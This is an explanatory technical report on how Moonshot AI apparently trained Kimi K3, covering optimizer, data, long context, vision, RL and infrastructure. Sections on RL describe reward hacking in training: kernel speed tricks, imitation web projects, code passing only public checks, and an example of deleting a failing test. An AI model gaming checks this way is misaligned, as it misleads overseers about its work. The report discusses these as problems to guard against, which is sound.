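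### Per-Head Muon

An optimizer sets how much each weight changes at each training step. It uses gradients, which indicate how changing each weight would affect the model's error. AdamW, the long-standing default for language models, scales the change to each weight separately. K2 and K3 use Muon, which computes the update for each weight matrix as a whole.

Muon first adds the new gradient to a fading sum of earlier ones, called the momentum. This matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. Muon then orthogonalizes the momentum by replacing all the singular values with 1, and uses the result, UVᵀ, as the update, apart from a scaling factor. If the momentum has singular values of 10 and 0.1, using it directly as the update would change the weights 100 times as much along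 the first direction as along the second, while Muon changes them equally along both. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz steps.

In Hernanz's smaller model, Muon reached a validation loss of 3.177, compared with 3.255 for AdamW, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. But Muon can make training unstable. For K2, Moonshot added QK-clip, which shrinks query and key weights when attention scores grow too large. *Kimi K2* reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

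For K3, Moonshot changed how Muon handles attention. The query matrix of a Kimi Delta Attention layer has 7,168 columns and 12,288 rows, with 128 rows for each of the layer's 96 heads. Ordinary Muon orthogonalizes it as one matrix, although the heads work independently. The update has at most 7,168 singular values, all equal to 1, so the squares of its entries add up to at most 7,168 across all the heads. A head with large gradients can account for more of this total, which leaves less for the others.

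Per-Head Muon splits the momentum matrix by head and orthogonalizes each 128-row block separately. The squared entries of each block add up to 128, so every head gets an update of the same size, regardless of the other heads' gradients. Orthogonalizing 96 small blocks also takes dozens of times less arithmetic than orthogonalizing one large matrix. arxiviq describes the method but cites no comparison with ordinary Muon, so the benefit to K3 is unclear.

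Muon also made it harder to balance the experts in the first expert layer, where the gap between the largest and smallest bias averaged 0.194 under Muon and 0.084 under AdamW. With Muon, the vectors entering that layer's router pointed in more similar directions, so most tokens preferred the same experts. Hernanz had expected Muon to make balancing easier because it makes the updates about the same size for all experts. Under AdamW, experts with more tokens tend to get larger updates, which can make busy experts even busier.

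Moonshot does not list any of K3's weight matrices as excluded from Muon, which suggests that it trained the routers with Muon too. If K3 behaves like Hernanz's models, Quantile Balancing is most useful in the layer where Muon causes the most trouble. However, those models have roughly a thousandth of K3's activated parameters, and part of the effect came from the learning rate. Halving Muon's learning rate in the smaller model removed about three quarters of the increase and slightly improved the loss.

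## Pre-training data, long context and vision

Pre-training is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents. Moonshot AI pre-trained Kimi K3 on text and images together and raised the context length to a million tokens in four stages. Moonshot has not published the datasets or disclosed the number of training tokens.

### The text corpus

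K3's pre-training text comes from the same four areas as K2's: web pages, code, mathematics and knowledge (texts dense with facts). For K2, Moonshot checked the data in each area for correctness and quality, and ran experiments to find which data helped the model.

Good factual text is scarce, and training on a text once is often not enough for a model to learn its facts. Repeating the text helps less each time, and the model starts to memorize the wording. Moonshot therefore has a language model rewrite the text in other styles and from other points of view, a method it developed for K2 and used again for K3. jianyuh (2025) explains in *Read on Kimi-K2* that the model rewrites a long document in chunks, continuing each one from those already rewritten so that the document stays coherent. For K2, Moonshot then compared the meaning of the new version with the original. It also rewrote mathematical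 texts as "learning notes", which are closer to what a student writes while studying a subject.

*Kimi K2* tested the method by training on the same factual material in three ways and then asking the model short factual questions from the SimpleQA test.

| Training material | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text, read 10 times | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version, read 10 times | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions, each read once | 28.9% |

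Each fact appeared about ten times in training in every case, so the gain comes from the wording, and most of it came from the first rewrite. Moonshot made at most two rewritten versions of its larger collections, which also limited the errors a rewriting model could add. The experiment tested only recall of facts, so it doesn't show whether the mathematical learning notes help.

### From 8,000 tokens to a million

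Moonshot trained K3 on sequences of up to 8K tokens, then 64K, 256K and finally 1M. According to Neurohive, the first two stages belong to the main part of pre-training and the last two to the cooldown, which is the final part of pre-training, when the changes to the weights get small.

Training starts with short sequences to save compute, because K3's 24 full-attention layers do more work per token as the sequence gets longer. The table gives a rough estimate, assuming that one document fills the window and that K3's full-attention heads are the same size as K2.5's.

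| Context length | Average number of earlier tokens | Full attention's arithmetic, compared with the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | 4,096 | 3% |
| 64K | 32,768 | 23% |
| 256K | 131,072 | 93% |
| 1M | 524,288 | 370% |

By this estimate, a token in the last stage takes about 4.6 times as much arithmetic as one in the first. If 2% of all tokens were in million-token sequences and the rest in 8K ones, total training computation would rise by only 7%. If K3 used full attention in all 93 layers, a token in the last stage would take about 14 times as much arithmetic as one in the first.

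The specification page *Kimi K2.5* on Glenn K. Lockwood's website lists a base context length of 4K tokens for that model. Moonshot extended it to 256K with YaRN, which slows down the rotations that encode a token's position. K3 has no position encoding, so it didn't need this rescaling.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, whose model also combines KDA with full attention, reports a similar schedule of 8K, 32K and 256K tokens. Extending the 32K stage barely improved the model's results on long-context tests, so its developers did most of the extension training at 256K. This suggests that models of this kind need little training at intermediate lengths, though the AliceAI model has only 80 billion parameters and a context window a quarter the size of K3's.

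Training on long documents alone does not teach a model to use distant information, because in most of them the last few pages are enough to predict the next word fairly well. Moonshot therefore made synthetic long documents by shuffling and joining shorter documents and parts of tasks, so that the model could solve the task only by collecting information from across the context window. One such document might have a contract near the start, an amendment 400,000 tokens later and a question about the current terms at the end. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), some of this material included images.

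Training programs pack several short documents into one sequence to avoid wasting space. Rots lists "document-isolated packing" among the methods in Moonshot's report. Isolation stops a token from drawing on unrelated documents in the same sequence. In the KDA layers, this means clearing the memory matrix at each document boundary. Moonshot would have to treat each synthetic long document as a single document, because isolating the texts joined to make it would prevent the model from learning the connections between them.

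It is unclear how evenly K3 uses its context window. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Moonshot reports test scores at a million tokens but no measurements of where the model's attention goes. Earlier work on gated attention found that a gate cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, but it only tested contexts up to 128,000 tokens. K3 may have learned to search the whole window, or its scores may depend mostly on a few easily found passages.

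### The visual corpus

AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a separate copy of K3's image encoder, comes with a summary of the visual training data. The data includes captioned images, documents that mix text and pictures, images of text for the model to read, and video. In some examples, the model has to give an object's position in an image, either in pixels or as a fraction of the image's width and height.

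The corpus also includes code paired with the image it produces, along with material such as web pages, SVG drawings, games, 3D objects and computer-aided designs. The code for a drawing determines everything in the picture, whereas a caption leaves most of it out. Software can render such code automatically, so large numbers of exact pairs are easy to produce. A model can learn from these pairs to write code that reproduces a screenshot and to recognize which part of the code put a button in the wrong place. Both skills help a coding agent that checks its work by looking at the screen.

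*Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that, with a fixed budget of text and image tokens, including a smaller share of images from the start of training worked better than adding a large share late. Developers have often done the latter, on the theory that a model should master language first. K3 follows the K2.5 result. Its text and image tokens form one sequence, and arxiviq reports no separate stage for fitting the two together.

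### An image encoder trained from scratch

K3 uses an image encoder, MoonViT-V2, to convert images into vectors that its language model can process. The encoder has 401 million parameters in 27 layers. It cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. It then joins the vectors of every 2-by-2 group of patches, and a small network converts the result into one token, a vector of the length K3's other layers use. The largest image, 3,584 pixels on each side, has 65,536 patches and becomes 16,384 tokens, so 64 such images would fill the context window. For video, the encoder also merges information from neighboring frames, although Moonshot's model card lists only text and images as K3's input.

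Most developers start from an encoder trained with contrastive pre-training, which teaches it to give an image a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. SigLIP is a widely used example, and Moonshot's previous encoder, MoonViT-3D, started from it. K3's encoder, MoonViT-V2, started from random weights and learned only from next-token prediction. When K3 predicted the text after an image badly, the error signal passed back through the language model into the encoder.

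Moonshot compared the two encoders by gradient norm, which indicates how much training would change their weights. A sudden jump can undo earlier learning or derail a training run. With the SigLIP start, the norm was higher throughout and spiked often, according to Neurohive. The norm stayed low and smooth for MoonViT-V2, which did as well as the SigLIP-based encoder on vision tests. Moonshot concluded that large multimodal models do not need to start from contrastive pre-training.

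The equal test scores support that conclusion for a developer with as many images as Moonshot. They do not show that SigLIP does harm, since the encoder with the spikes scored just as well, and Moonshot had already trained K2.5 successfully with MoonViT-3D. The cause of the spikes is uncertain. MoonViT-V2 has no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its results) and uses RMSNorm, and AI4Industry credits both these choices and the random start with steadier training. A fair test of the starting point would compare two encoders with the same design.

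Diogenes warns that a finding from a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a full multimodal corpus may not apply to small-scale fine-tuning. A team with a few hundred thousand images could still benefit from SigLIP's training on far more. Moonshot is also unlikely to have trained all of K3 twice to compare encoders, so at least one side of the comparison probably comes from a smaller or shorter run.

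### What 2.5 times better scaling means

Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2. Neurohive explains that K3's methods reach the same validation loss as K2's with about 40% of the arithmetic operations. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text kept out of its training data.

To get such a number, developers usually train a series of small models with increasing amounts of computation and fit a curve to their losses, once for the old methods and once for the new. They then compare how much computation it takes to reach the same loss on each curve. In Moonshot's earlier paper on Attention Residuals, the fitted loss was 1.891 × C^−0.057 for ordinary residual connections and 1.870 × C^−0.058 for the block version, where C is training computation in petaflop/s-days (about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations each). With C at 5.6, the block version's curve gives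 a loss of 1.692. The ordinary curve reaches that loss only when C is about 7.0, which gives the paper's factor of 1.25.

For K3, Moonshot first repeated its search for the best batch size, learning rate, model shape and ratio of training tokens to parameters, because a new architecture changes all of them. It then compared K3 with K2 on held-out data.

Training K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, based on its 32.6 billion activated parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens and a common rule of thumb of six operations per activated parameter per token. If the 2.5-fold gain holds at that scale, training with K3's methods would reach K2's final loss with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

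The improvement looks smaller when measured as loss. With an exponent of about −0.057, as in the Attention Residuals paper, 2.5 times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 5%. That can still make a model much more capable, but loss is only loosely related to performance on real tasks. The 2.5 figure also counts operations, so the savings in time and money depend on how well the hardware runs the new design.

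The claim is weakest where it depends on extrapolation. Training K2 took about 6,000 times as much computation as the Attention Residuals comparison at 5.6 petaflop/s-days. If the K2 and K3 curves come from similarly small models, a slight difference in slope could make the true gain at full size noticeably larger or smaller than 2.5.

Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison like this, as Moonshot found when it chose K3's learning-rate schedule. It compared a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, with one that holds it steady before a final drop. The best settings for the two differed even at the same model size and token count, so Moonshot searched for each schedule's settings separately, and the cosine schedule still performed better. Similarly, if Moonshot tuned K3's methods more thoroughly than K2's, some of the 2.5 comes from the extra tuning.

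In its report's abstract, Moonshot AI credits the gain jointly to the architecture and to "refined training and data recipes". Earlier papers allow a rough guess at how much some of the architectural changes contributed. *Kimi Linear* reported that its hybrid attention saved a factor of about 1.16. If that and the 1.25 from Attention Residuals carried over in full and did not overlap, they would account for a factor of 1.45 and leave about 1.7 for everything else. Making the experts sparser probably contributed little. *Kimi K2* found that going from 1 active expert in 32 to 1 in 48 saved a factor of 1.15, and K3 made a smaller change, from 1 in 48 to 1 in 56.

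The changes affect one another, so that sum is not a real breakdown. Better data can change the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and a new architecture can make a higher learning rate safe. Two changes that each save a factor of 1.5 alone might save only 1.8 together, and the share credited to each would then depend on which was applied first. Separating the effects of data and architecture would require at least training K3's architecture on K2's data and K2's architecture on K3's data, with settings retuned for each.

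## Reinforcement learning and the merging of nine models into one

After pre-training, Kimi K3 could continue almost any text, but it could not follow instructions reliably or carry out a long task with tools. Moonshot AI taught it these skills in three steps. The company first fine-tuned the model on examples of good work, then used reinforcement learning (RL) to make nine specialized versions. In RL, a model tries tasks, and training shifts it toward the attempts that earn higher rewards. Finally, the company trained a single model to act like all nine and released that model's weights.

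### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pre-training, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Moonshot's set favored records of agents working on complex tasks. Specialized models from earlier Kimi generations produced these records, according to Neurohive, and Moonshot checked them in several stages with help from human annotators. Moonshot also started training the model to work with 4-bit expert weights at this point.

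RL needs to start from a fine-tuned model. If every attempt at a task fails, they all earn the same reward, which gives no signal about which was better. A fine-tuned model succeeds some of the time, so training can compare good attempts with bad ones.

### Three domains and three levels of effort

Moonshot trained K2 on different kinds of tasks together, in what *Kimi K2* calls a joint RL stage. For K3, it split the training into three domains (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and three levels of reasoning effort (low, high and max). Each of the nine combinations produced a complete model with all 2.8 trillion parameters. These nine models are unrelated to the 896 experts inside each layer.

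*Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* explains the split by a "seesaw effect", in which training one model for several goals at once improves one ability and weakens another. For example, a model that practices giving quick answers may start to skip the checks that a coding agent needs. Training separate models avoids this conflict during RL, but Moonshot then has to deal with it when merging the models.

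Moonshot controls effort with a token budget. Each problem has its own initial budget, and an attempt that exceeds it gets a reward of −1. Training starts with large budgets, and Moonshot then lowers a multiplier on them step by step to produce models that use fewer tokens. The low-effort model in a domain therefore seems to come from a later stage of the same training as the max-effort model.

The table shows how this works for a problem with an initial budget of 40,000 tokens. The numbers are invented, and a correct answer within the budget is assumed to earn 1 and a wrong one 0.

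| Attempt | Budget 40,000 | Budget 20,000 | Budget 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after 8,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct after 30,000 tokens | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong after 15,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With a budget of 20,000, the slow correct answer earns less than the faster wrong one. A model near its limit should therefore stop and guess, unless it has a better than even chance of finishing correctly in time. Each problem needs its own budget because a single limit would either cut off the hard problems or put no pressure on the easy ones.

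The rule does not reward shorter attempts within the budget, so an attempt that uses 8,000 tokens earns no more than one that uses 19,000. A penalty on every token would always favor the shortest answer, even when the extra tokens were used to check the result.

Starting with the large budget also makes sense because a model can find a long solution first and then learn to shorten it, while a model that began under a tight limit might never find one. K3's launch followed the same order, with Moonshot AI offering only max effort on July 16 and promising the low and high settings for later updates.

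### Pausing unfinished attempts

An attempt at a task is called a rollout. In the simplest form of RL, the model generates a batch of rollouts, the trainer updates the weights, and the next batch starts with the new weights. The update has to wait for the slowest rollout. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes a little over three minutes, while one of a million tokens takes five and a half hours. Most of the GPUs would be nearly idle during those hours.

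Moonshot therefore stops generating once a fraction λ of the rollouts has finished, as codepointer explains. If λ were 0.9 and the batch had 1,000 rollouts, the software would pause the last 100, update the weights and continue those 100 in the next round. *APRIL* (2025) describes a closely related method, which starts more rollouts than the batch needs, stops when enough have finished, and stores the rest to resume later.

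A coding agent also has files, running programs and perhaps a half-finished installation. Moonshot's AgentENV sandboxes freeze these along with the rollout, so the agent finds them unchanged when it resumes.

Million-token rollouts also need a lot of memory. K3's Kimi Delta Attention layers limit this because their memory use doesn't grow with the context, and Moonshot moves parts of the other layers' cache to ordinary computer memory. According to codepointer, an RL experiment with a million-token context fits on a few hundred GPUs, with generation and training sharing the same machines.

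Pausing a rollout creates a problem because the policy, meaning the model's current way of choosing tokens, changes with every update. If a round lasted half an hour, a rollout of five and a half hours would contain text from about 11 versions of the model. The standard RL update assumes that the current version wrote all of it. If an earlier version chose a token with a probability of 10% and the current one would choose it only 1% of the time, training would treat that choice as normal for the current model, even though it has become rare.

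Moonshot limits this mismatch with per-token regularization, a term added in training that restricts how far each token's probability can move. This suits a rollout generated by many versions of the model, because the trainer can compare each token with the version that generated it. A single comparison for the whole rollout would mix recent text with text that is hours old.

The company had trained on outdated rollouts before. Xu, Lu and colleagues note that for Kimi k1.5 and K2 it used policy mirror descent, which does not require every rollout to come from the current policy. They were surprised by how little open research there was on the method.

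The developer also has to decide what to do with the saved attention cache, which the old weights computed. *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL* compares the options. Recomputing the cache with the new weights means processing the whole text again, which takes a lot of compute after several hundred thousand tokens. Keeping the old cache takes less compute, but the new model then generates text using a cache computed by an earlier version. The developer can also let the old version finish its own rollouts, which avoids mixing versions but makes the whole rollout more outdated. In its report's abstract, Moonshot AI mentions "persistent rollout and sandbox states", which suggests that it keeps at least part of the cache.

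A smaller mismatch exists even without pauses, because the programs that generate text and those that train the model compute slightly different probabilities. Moonshot uses the same 4-bit scheme in both. Applied Compute found in its own training runs on K3 that generating with 4-bit weights and training with 16-bit ones produced about the same mismatch as using 16 bits for both, so low precision seems to add little, at least for K3.

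### Merging the nine models

Moonshot merges the nine models by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), with the nine as teachers and one further model as the student. For each task, the student generates a rollout. The teacher for that domain and effort level then computes the probability it assigns to each token in the rollout.

The student's reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by its own, clipped to a fixed range. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another developer's coding model, writes out a reward of this type in full. With the limit that arxiviq calls R_max in K3's version, it is:

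rₜ = clip( log [ π_teacher(yₜ | hₜ) / π_student(yₜ | hₜ) ], −R_max, R_max )

Here yₜ is the token the student generated and hₜ is everything before it. The reward rₜ is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, negative if it gives a lower one, and zero if the two are equal. Training minimizes −rₜ log π_student(yₜ | hₜ), averaged over the tokens. It treats rₜ as a fixed number (the "stop-gradient" in K3's formula), so the weight updates come only from differentiating the log-probability.

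Suppose the student is fixing a program and one test still fails. The student gives the next word "delete" a probability of 40%, as the start of a plan to remove the test, and gives "read" and "run" 30% each. It samples "delete". The coding teacher gives that word 5%, so the reward is log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.08, which is inside the range if R_max is 5.

The update lowers the student's score for "delete" and raises the other two. If training adjusted these three scores directly, with a step size of 0.1, the probability of "delete" would fall from 40% to about 36%. If the teacher had given the word a probability of one in 100,000, the raw reward would have been −10.6, and clipping would have limited it to −5 to keep a few extreme disagreements from dominating the update.

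The teacher depends on the effort level, so the same token can get opposite rewards. Halfway through an easy problem, a low-effort teacher may assign a high probability to ending the reasoning, while the max-effort teacher assigns a higher probability to another check. The student therefore has to learn to follow the effort setting.

### Why the student writes the text

Older forms of distillation have the teacher write the answers and train the student to predict them word for word. This is simple, but the student only practices on the teacher's text. When it later makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation that its training never covered, and one mistake can lead to others. This matters most for agents, whose tasks can run to hundreds of steps. With MOPD, the student gets the teacher's judgment on the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow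 its own mistakes.

MOPD also provides much more feedback than ordinary RL. In ordinary RL, a rollout of 300,000 tokens might receive a single reward for passing its tests, with no indication of which tokens helped, whereas in MOPD a teacher rates every token. The ratings have the same form as RL rewards, so Moonshot could use its RL software, including partial rollouts, for this stage too.

The main weakness is that the teacher scores only what the student generates, so no reward leads the student to a good approach it never generates. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps the student's text but takes the next token from the teacher at each step, so the student also learns about tokens it would not have chosen. A second weakness is that the teacher's guidance can be poor when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would have generated.

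K3's version uses little of the information in the teacher's probabilities. In the example above, "read" and "run" rise equally, even if the teacher would almost always produce "read". The student learns the difference only when it writes those words in other rollouts. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 compares the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. Doing the same for K3 would mean comparing about 160,000 probabilities per token instead of one.

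Evidence from other models is mixed on how much this matters. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compared a reward like K3's with a method that matches several likely tokens at each position, and the matching method gave better results overall. Its student had only 0.8 billion parameters and its task was reading documents, so the result may not apply to K3. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a reward of +1 when the teacher's probability was higher than the student's, and −1 when it was lower, worked at least as well as the usual objective. If only the direction of that difference matters much, Moonshot lost little by clipping its size.

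DeepSeek had already used MOPD to merge more than ten specialists into V4. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* describes K3's contribution as using separate teachers for effort levels as well as domains. The article also calls the merger lossless, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Only one teacher guides each rollout, so an update for coding can still damage what the student learned from another teacher. For this reason, *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* proposes having all the teachers guide every rollout. None of the detailed accounts of Moonshot's report includes a table of scores for the student and its nine teachers, which would show how much K3 lost in the merger.

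This stage also differs from the distillation that US officials accuse Moonshot of because, as genaiassembling notes, Moonshot built all nine teachers itself. That doesn't settle whether the data in earlier stages included text from American models.

### Where the tasks came from

RL on this scale needs far more tasks than people could write, so Moonshot had agents build a knowledge graph, which is a map of topics. The agents extend it by searching the web, working from fields such as mathematics and chemistry down to subjects as narrow as GPU kernels, the small programs that do a GPU's calculations. To make a task, the software picks topics from the graph, turns them into search terms, and collects papers, blog posts and code repositories. A model then writes a task from this material. Moonshot can use the graph to see which subjects lack tasks, and combining topics produces problems that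 no textbook has.

In what Moonshot calls Autonomous Execution Tasks, the agent gets a goal, background information, constraints and a way to check its work, but no example solution or list of steps. The reward depends on the final state of the environment, not on the agent's own report. If the task were to correct a customer's record in an office application, the checker would look at the record and ignore any message from the agent saying it had made the correction.

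Some tasks have results that a program cannot check. Rots lists an "agentic generative reward model" among the parts of Moonshot's post-training, which means a language model judges some of the work. This model can grade an essay or a research summary, but it may score a well-written wrong answer too highly.

### Rewards that expect cheating

A model under training keeps whatever earns rewards, including tricks that satisfy the checker without doing the job. Moonshot's accounts of its GPU kernel tasks name three. The model's code has to give correct results, and the reward depends on how fast it runs compared with an expert's version. The reward then includes penalties for these shortcuts:

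- **CUDA-graph replay** records a series of GPU operations and plays it back. This cuts the time spent starting each operation, so the test runs faster although the kernel itself is no better.
- **Input caching** saves the result for an input the code has seen, then returns it when the timed test repeats that input.
- **Precision reduction** does the arithmetic with fewer bits, which is faster but less accurate.

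All three have legitimate uses in programming and would often pass a test of correctness alone. Moonshot had to decide that they did not count as solving this particular task.

In web development tasks, a project gets no reward if it fails to build or only imitates the requested product, for example with a picture of a calculator that might look right in a screenshot but doesn't work.

The Autonomous Execution Tasks use two checkers. The agent can run the public checker any number of times and gets detailed feedback. A hidden checker then tests the result on cases the agent has not seen, so code that returns the right answers only for the public cases would pass the first check and fail the second. The hidden checker still covers only the cases its designers thought of, and training will favor any cheat that passes both. Moonshot's defenses are sensible, but the accounts of its report include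 no figure for how often K3 cheated with or without them.

### Varying the tools and prompts

Coding harnesses differ in the tools they give a model. One may offer a tool called "edit_file", while another may require the model to change files with shell commands. A model trained in only one harness can memorize that harness's tool names and prompt format and then do worse in others.

Moonshot built a harness from interchangeable parts, including tools, system prompts, memory, ways of shortening the context, and helper agents. It can arrange these parts to imitate its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, or the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, and it used different arrangements for different groups of tasks. This variety is especially useful for an open-weight model, because Moonshot cannot know which software users will run the model in.

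Codepointer's description leaves open whether each group of tasks always came with the same arrangement of tools. If it did, K3 could have learned to associate certain tools with certain kinds of work. Training on the same task with several arrangements would teach it more directly that the goal stays the same when the tools change.

### Little evidence for the separate choices

In its abstract, Moonshot credits RL across domains and effort levels with "compositional generalization", the ability to combine skills learned separately. The closest support in the report is a graph (reproduced by Neurohive) in which K3's scores and average number of tool-using steps both rise as Moonshot uses more computation for RL. The graph shows that more RL helped and that the model learned to work for longer, but not that training nine models was better than training one, or that varied harnesses and falling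 budgets made a difference.

Ablations would settle such questions, but none of the detailed accounts mentions one for post-training. Moonshot could have tested the split by training a single model on the same tasks with the same total computation and comparing it with the merged model. A full-size test would be very expensive, but the company published such comparisons on smaller models for its attention design.

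### Safety training

The accounts of the report describe no training to make K3 refuse dangerous requests, resist attempts to get around its refusals, or behave honestly outside its tasks. Rots's list of the post-training parts that Moonshot describes, from the chat format to the distillation, includes no safety stage. The protections against cheating concern whether K3 does its assigned work properly, and would not stop it from doing harmful work it was assigned.

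The main safety content in the accounts is a set of tests of how well K3 can find and exploit software flaws. These tests don't measure what the model will refuse. Moonshot may have included refusals in its fine-tuning examples or general RL tasks, as developers often do, but users have no description of them.

Outside testers therefore have to find out how the model behaves. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested refusals, honesty, jailbreaks and signs of misaligned goals in two setups. One was Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and a filter on requests. The other was the released weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no such filter. An organization that downloads K3 gets the trained weights but not the filter, so its copy may answer requests that Moonshot's service refuses. Because the two setups also differed in reasoning, a gap between their results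 would not by itself show how much the filter contributed.

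## The infrastructure tools published with the model

The main programs that Moonshot AI published from Kimi K3's training are MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentENV. All three have the MIT license, according to Xu Youyang's *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* ("Beyond a million tokens, Kimi K3 learns to 'pause'", 2026). FlashKDA had been public since April 2026, and the other two came out with the weights.

### How MoonEP evens out the work

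Expert parallelism spreads a model's experts over a group of GPUs. With E experts on R GPUs, each GPU holds E/R experts, and the whole group has to wait for the busiest GPU, as LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) explains. Quantile Balancing evens out the experts' loads from one step to the next, but the loads can still be uneven within any single step.

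A common remedy is to keep extra copies of popular experts, which helps on average but can't suit every batch. MoonEP instead makes new copies at each step, after the router has chosen the experts. If each GPU starts with S tokens and each token goes to K experts, MoonEP gives every GPU exactly S × K pieces of work, which is an equal share.

The planner, whose code codepointer reproduces, finds the GPU furthest above its share of the work and the one furthest below, and moves just enough work to bring the second up to its share. It repeats this until all the loads are equal. MoonEP then copies the weights of the experts needed for the moved work into spare slots on the receiving GPUs. During training, it also adds the gradients from each copy to those of the original expert.

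Suppose four GPUs hold eight experts, two each, and a fair share is 100 pieces of work.

| Step | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads from the router | 220 | 110 | 50 | 20 |
| GPU 1 passes 80 to GPU 4 | 140 | 110 | 50 | 100 |
| GPU 1 passes 50 to GPU 3 | 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| GPU 2 passes 10 to GPU 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without MoonEP, the other three GPUs would wait while GPU 1 worked through 220 pieces.

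No GPU ever needs more than E/R spare experts, or two in this example. Each move brings the receiving GPU exactly to its share, and the planner then makes no further changes to it. A GPU therefore receives work at most once, from one other GPU. The sending GPU still has a surplus, so it hasn't received any work, and everything it sends belongs to its own E/R experts. It always has enough to send, because it holds more than S × K pieces and no GPU can be short by more than that. Moonshot proves the bound in its report. According to codepointer, two similar methods, ECHO and UltraEP, set the number of spare experts in advance and can stall when no plan fits.

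If 64 GPUs shared K3's 896 experts, the bound would be 14 experts. Each expert takes about 66 megabytes in a 16-bit format, so the spare slots would take 0.9 gigabytes per GPU, plus 1.8 gigabytes for their gradients. All layers use the same slots in turn. With eight GPUs, the bound would rise to 112 experts and the extra memory, including gradients, to about 22 gigabytes per GPU. For inference, MoonEP's developers recommend three or four slots. A GPU that needs more experts reads their weights from the home GPU, which is slightly slower.

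Equal loads also fix the size of the buffer that receives the tokens at S × K rows, plus a little padding. With S = 8,192 tokens per GPU and K = 16 experts per token, as in K3, the buffer takes 0.94 gigabytes. DeepEP, DeepSeek's widely used library for the same job, has to leave room for every token in the group going to one GPU, so its buffer is R times as large, or 60 gigabytes in a group of R = 64 GPUs. A fixed size lets the CPU start each layer without waiting for a token count, and it keeps the GPU's memory from breaking up into pieces too small to use.

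Copying one K3 expert to another GPU takes as much traffic as sending 9,216 tokens, so the method suits training, where batches are large. MoonEP saves some other traffic by sending a token only once to a GPU that holds several of the experts that token needs.

The library's documentation, *MoonEP* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares it with DeepEP v2 on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. As loads became more uneven, MoonEP's communication time stayed almost flat while DeepEP's rose. Including the time for planning and copying, MoonEP took about as long as DeepEP to send out the tokens when loads were fairly even, and less time when they were not. In a training test, DeepEP slowed down and eventually ran out of memory, while MoonEP's time per step did not change.

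In these tests, the busiest expert got up to 21 times its fair share. Training with Quantile Balancing should rarely come near that imbalance, so the gain in practice is probably smaller. MarkTechPost's *Moonshot AI Open-Sources MoonEP* lists default settings of 384 experts and 8 per token, the same as K2's. The published tests don't cover K3's dimensions or larger groups of GPUs.

In its July 27 announcement, Moonshot AI attributes K3's 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency partly to MoonEP. This is doubtful because the gain is measured in arithmetic operations, and MoonEP reduces only the time GPUs spend waiting.

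### FlashKDA's two kernels

FlashKDA does the KDA calculation when the model reads a prompt. It processes the prompt in chunks of 16 tokens. The effects of a chunk's tokens on one another don't depend on any other chunk, so a GPU can calculate them for all chunks at once. But the GPU has to update the memory matrix one chunk at a time, because each chunk starts from the matrix the previous one left.

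An early version did the parallel and serial work in one kernel, and the parallel work had to wait for the serial work. The published version splits them into two kernels. The first prepares all the chunks and saves the results. The second goes through the chunks in order and keeps each head's matrix in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. The split made the whole calculation at least 15% faster, according to codepointer.

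Most of the mathematics in the first kernel concerns the corrections that KDA makes before it writes a value. Each token's correction depends on those of earlier tokens in the chunk. FlashKDA puts these dependencies in a 16-by-16 matrix L, whose entries are all below the diagonal, and inverts I + L to solve for every correction at once:

(I + L)⁻¹ = (I − L)(I + L²)(I + L⁴)(I + L⁸)

The formula is exact because no chain of dependencies can be longer than the chunk, so L¹⁶ is zero. It takes only a few small matrix multiplications, which the GPU's Tensor Cores do quickly. Chunks of 64 tokens, the default in the open-source library flash-linear-attention, would need two more factors, larger matrices and extra rescaling.

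Moonshot reports that FlashKDA is 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as flash-linear-attention at processing prompts on an H20, but this measures only the KDA calculation. If KDA took a fifth of K3's total prompt-processing time, doubling its speed would shorten the total by a tenth.

Developers can use FlashKDA inside flash-linear-attention without rewriting their programs. Its requirements include an Nvidia GPU of the Hopper generation or newer and attention heads of exactly 128 numbers (*FlashKDA*, Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The library also works only with bounded retention factors, so it cannot speed up Moonshot's older Kimi Linear model.

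The public version of FlashKDA covers only the forward pass, in which a model computes its output. Training also needs a backward pass to calculate gradients, and Moonshot has kept its kernel for that pass private. Siems and colleagues left FlashKDA out of their speed tests for this reason. Anyone else who trains a KDA model has to use flash-linear-attention's kernels or write new ones.

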